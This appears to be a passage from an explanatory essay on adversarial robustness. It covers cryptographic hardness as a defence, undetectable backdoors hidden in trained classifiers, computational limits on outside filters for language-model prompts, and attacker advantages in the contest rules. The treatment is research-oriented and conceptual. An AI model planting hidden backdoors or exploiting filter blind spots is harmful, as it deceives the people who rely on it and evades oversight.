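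Computational hardness can also protect a defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs a learning task in which adversarial examples exist but no fast attacker can find them, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Digital signatures are protected in the same way, since forged signatures exist as strings of bits but nobody without the secret key can produce one in a reasonable time. The construction modifies a natural learning problem, and whether something similar is possible for image classification is left open. The paper also proves that this kind of robustness requires some computational hardness.

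Cryptography can also work against the defender. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed in 2022 that someone who trains a classifier for a client can hide a backdoor in it. Anyone with the secret key can change the classifier's answer on any input by altering the input slightly. A client who tests the classifier's answers cannot distinguish it from one without a backdoor in any reasonable time. A classifier could therefore pass every practical test of robustness and still have an adversarial example near every input.

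*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) shows that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are computational barriers to filtering a language model's harmful prompts and responses from outside the model. Such filters cannot see inside the model, and a filter with less computing power than the model may be unable to recognise what the model can understand. Updating the filter would not remove the barrier. The paper concludes that judgement has to be part of the model itself. These are worst-case results and do not estimate how often existing filters fail.

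### Theorems, training and the rules of the game

Few of the theorems show a disadvantage specific to fixed defenders. The geometric bounds, the overlaps that an attacker can create between classes, and the undecidable policies of Amer and colleagues apply equally to a defender that changes every hour. The theorems that do show one concern who moves last. They show that a defender who hides a random choice, or who sees the attacked inputs before answering, can sometimes do better than any fixed classifier, but each guarantee depends on assumptions that image networks are not known to meet.

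Much of what attackers exploit comes from current training methods. No two images of different classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset can be made identical within the usual perturbation budget, yet the most robust network on RobustBench misclassifies about a quarter of test images under attack. A better-trained classifier would leave attackers fewer errors to exploit, and it could remain fixed.

The rest of the disadvantage comes from the rules of the contest. The attacker moves last, needs only one success, can often retry without penalty, and can reuse what works. These rules would hurt a handwritten filter with a few errors as much as they hurt a neural network. The owner can change some of them by charging for attempts, limiting accounts, investigating failures or retiring a classifier once a mistake becomes known. An owner who publishes the classifier gives up most of that control, because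 attackers can then search their own copies for mistakes for as long as they like without anyone noticing.
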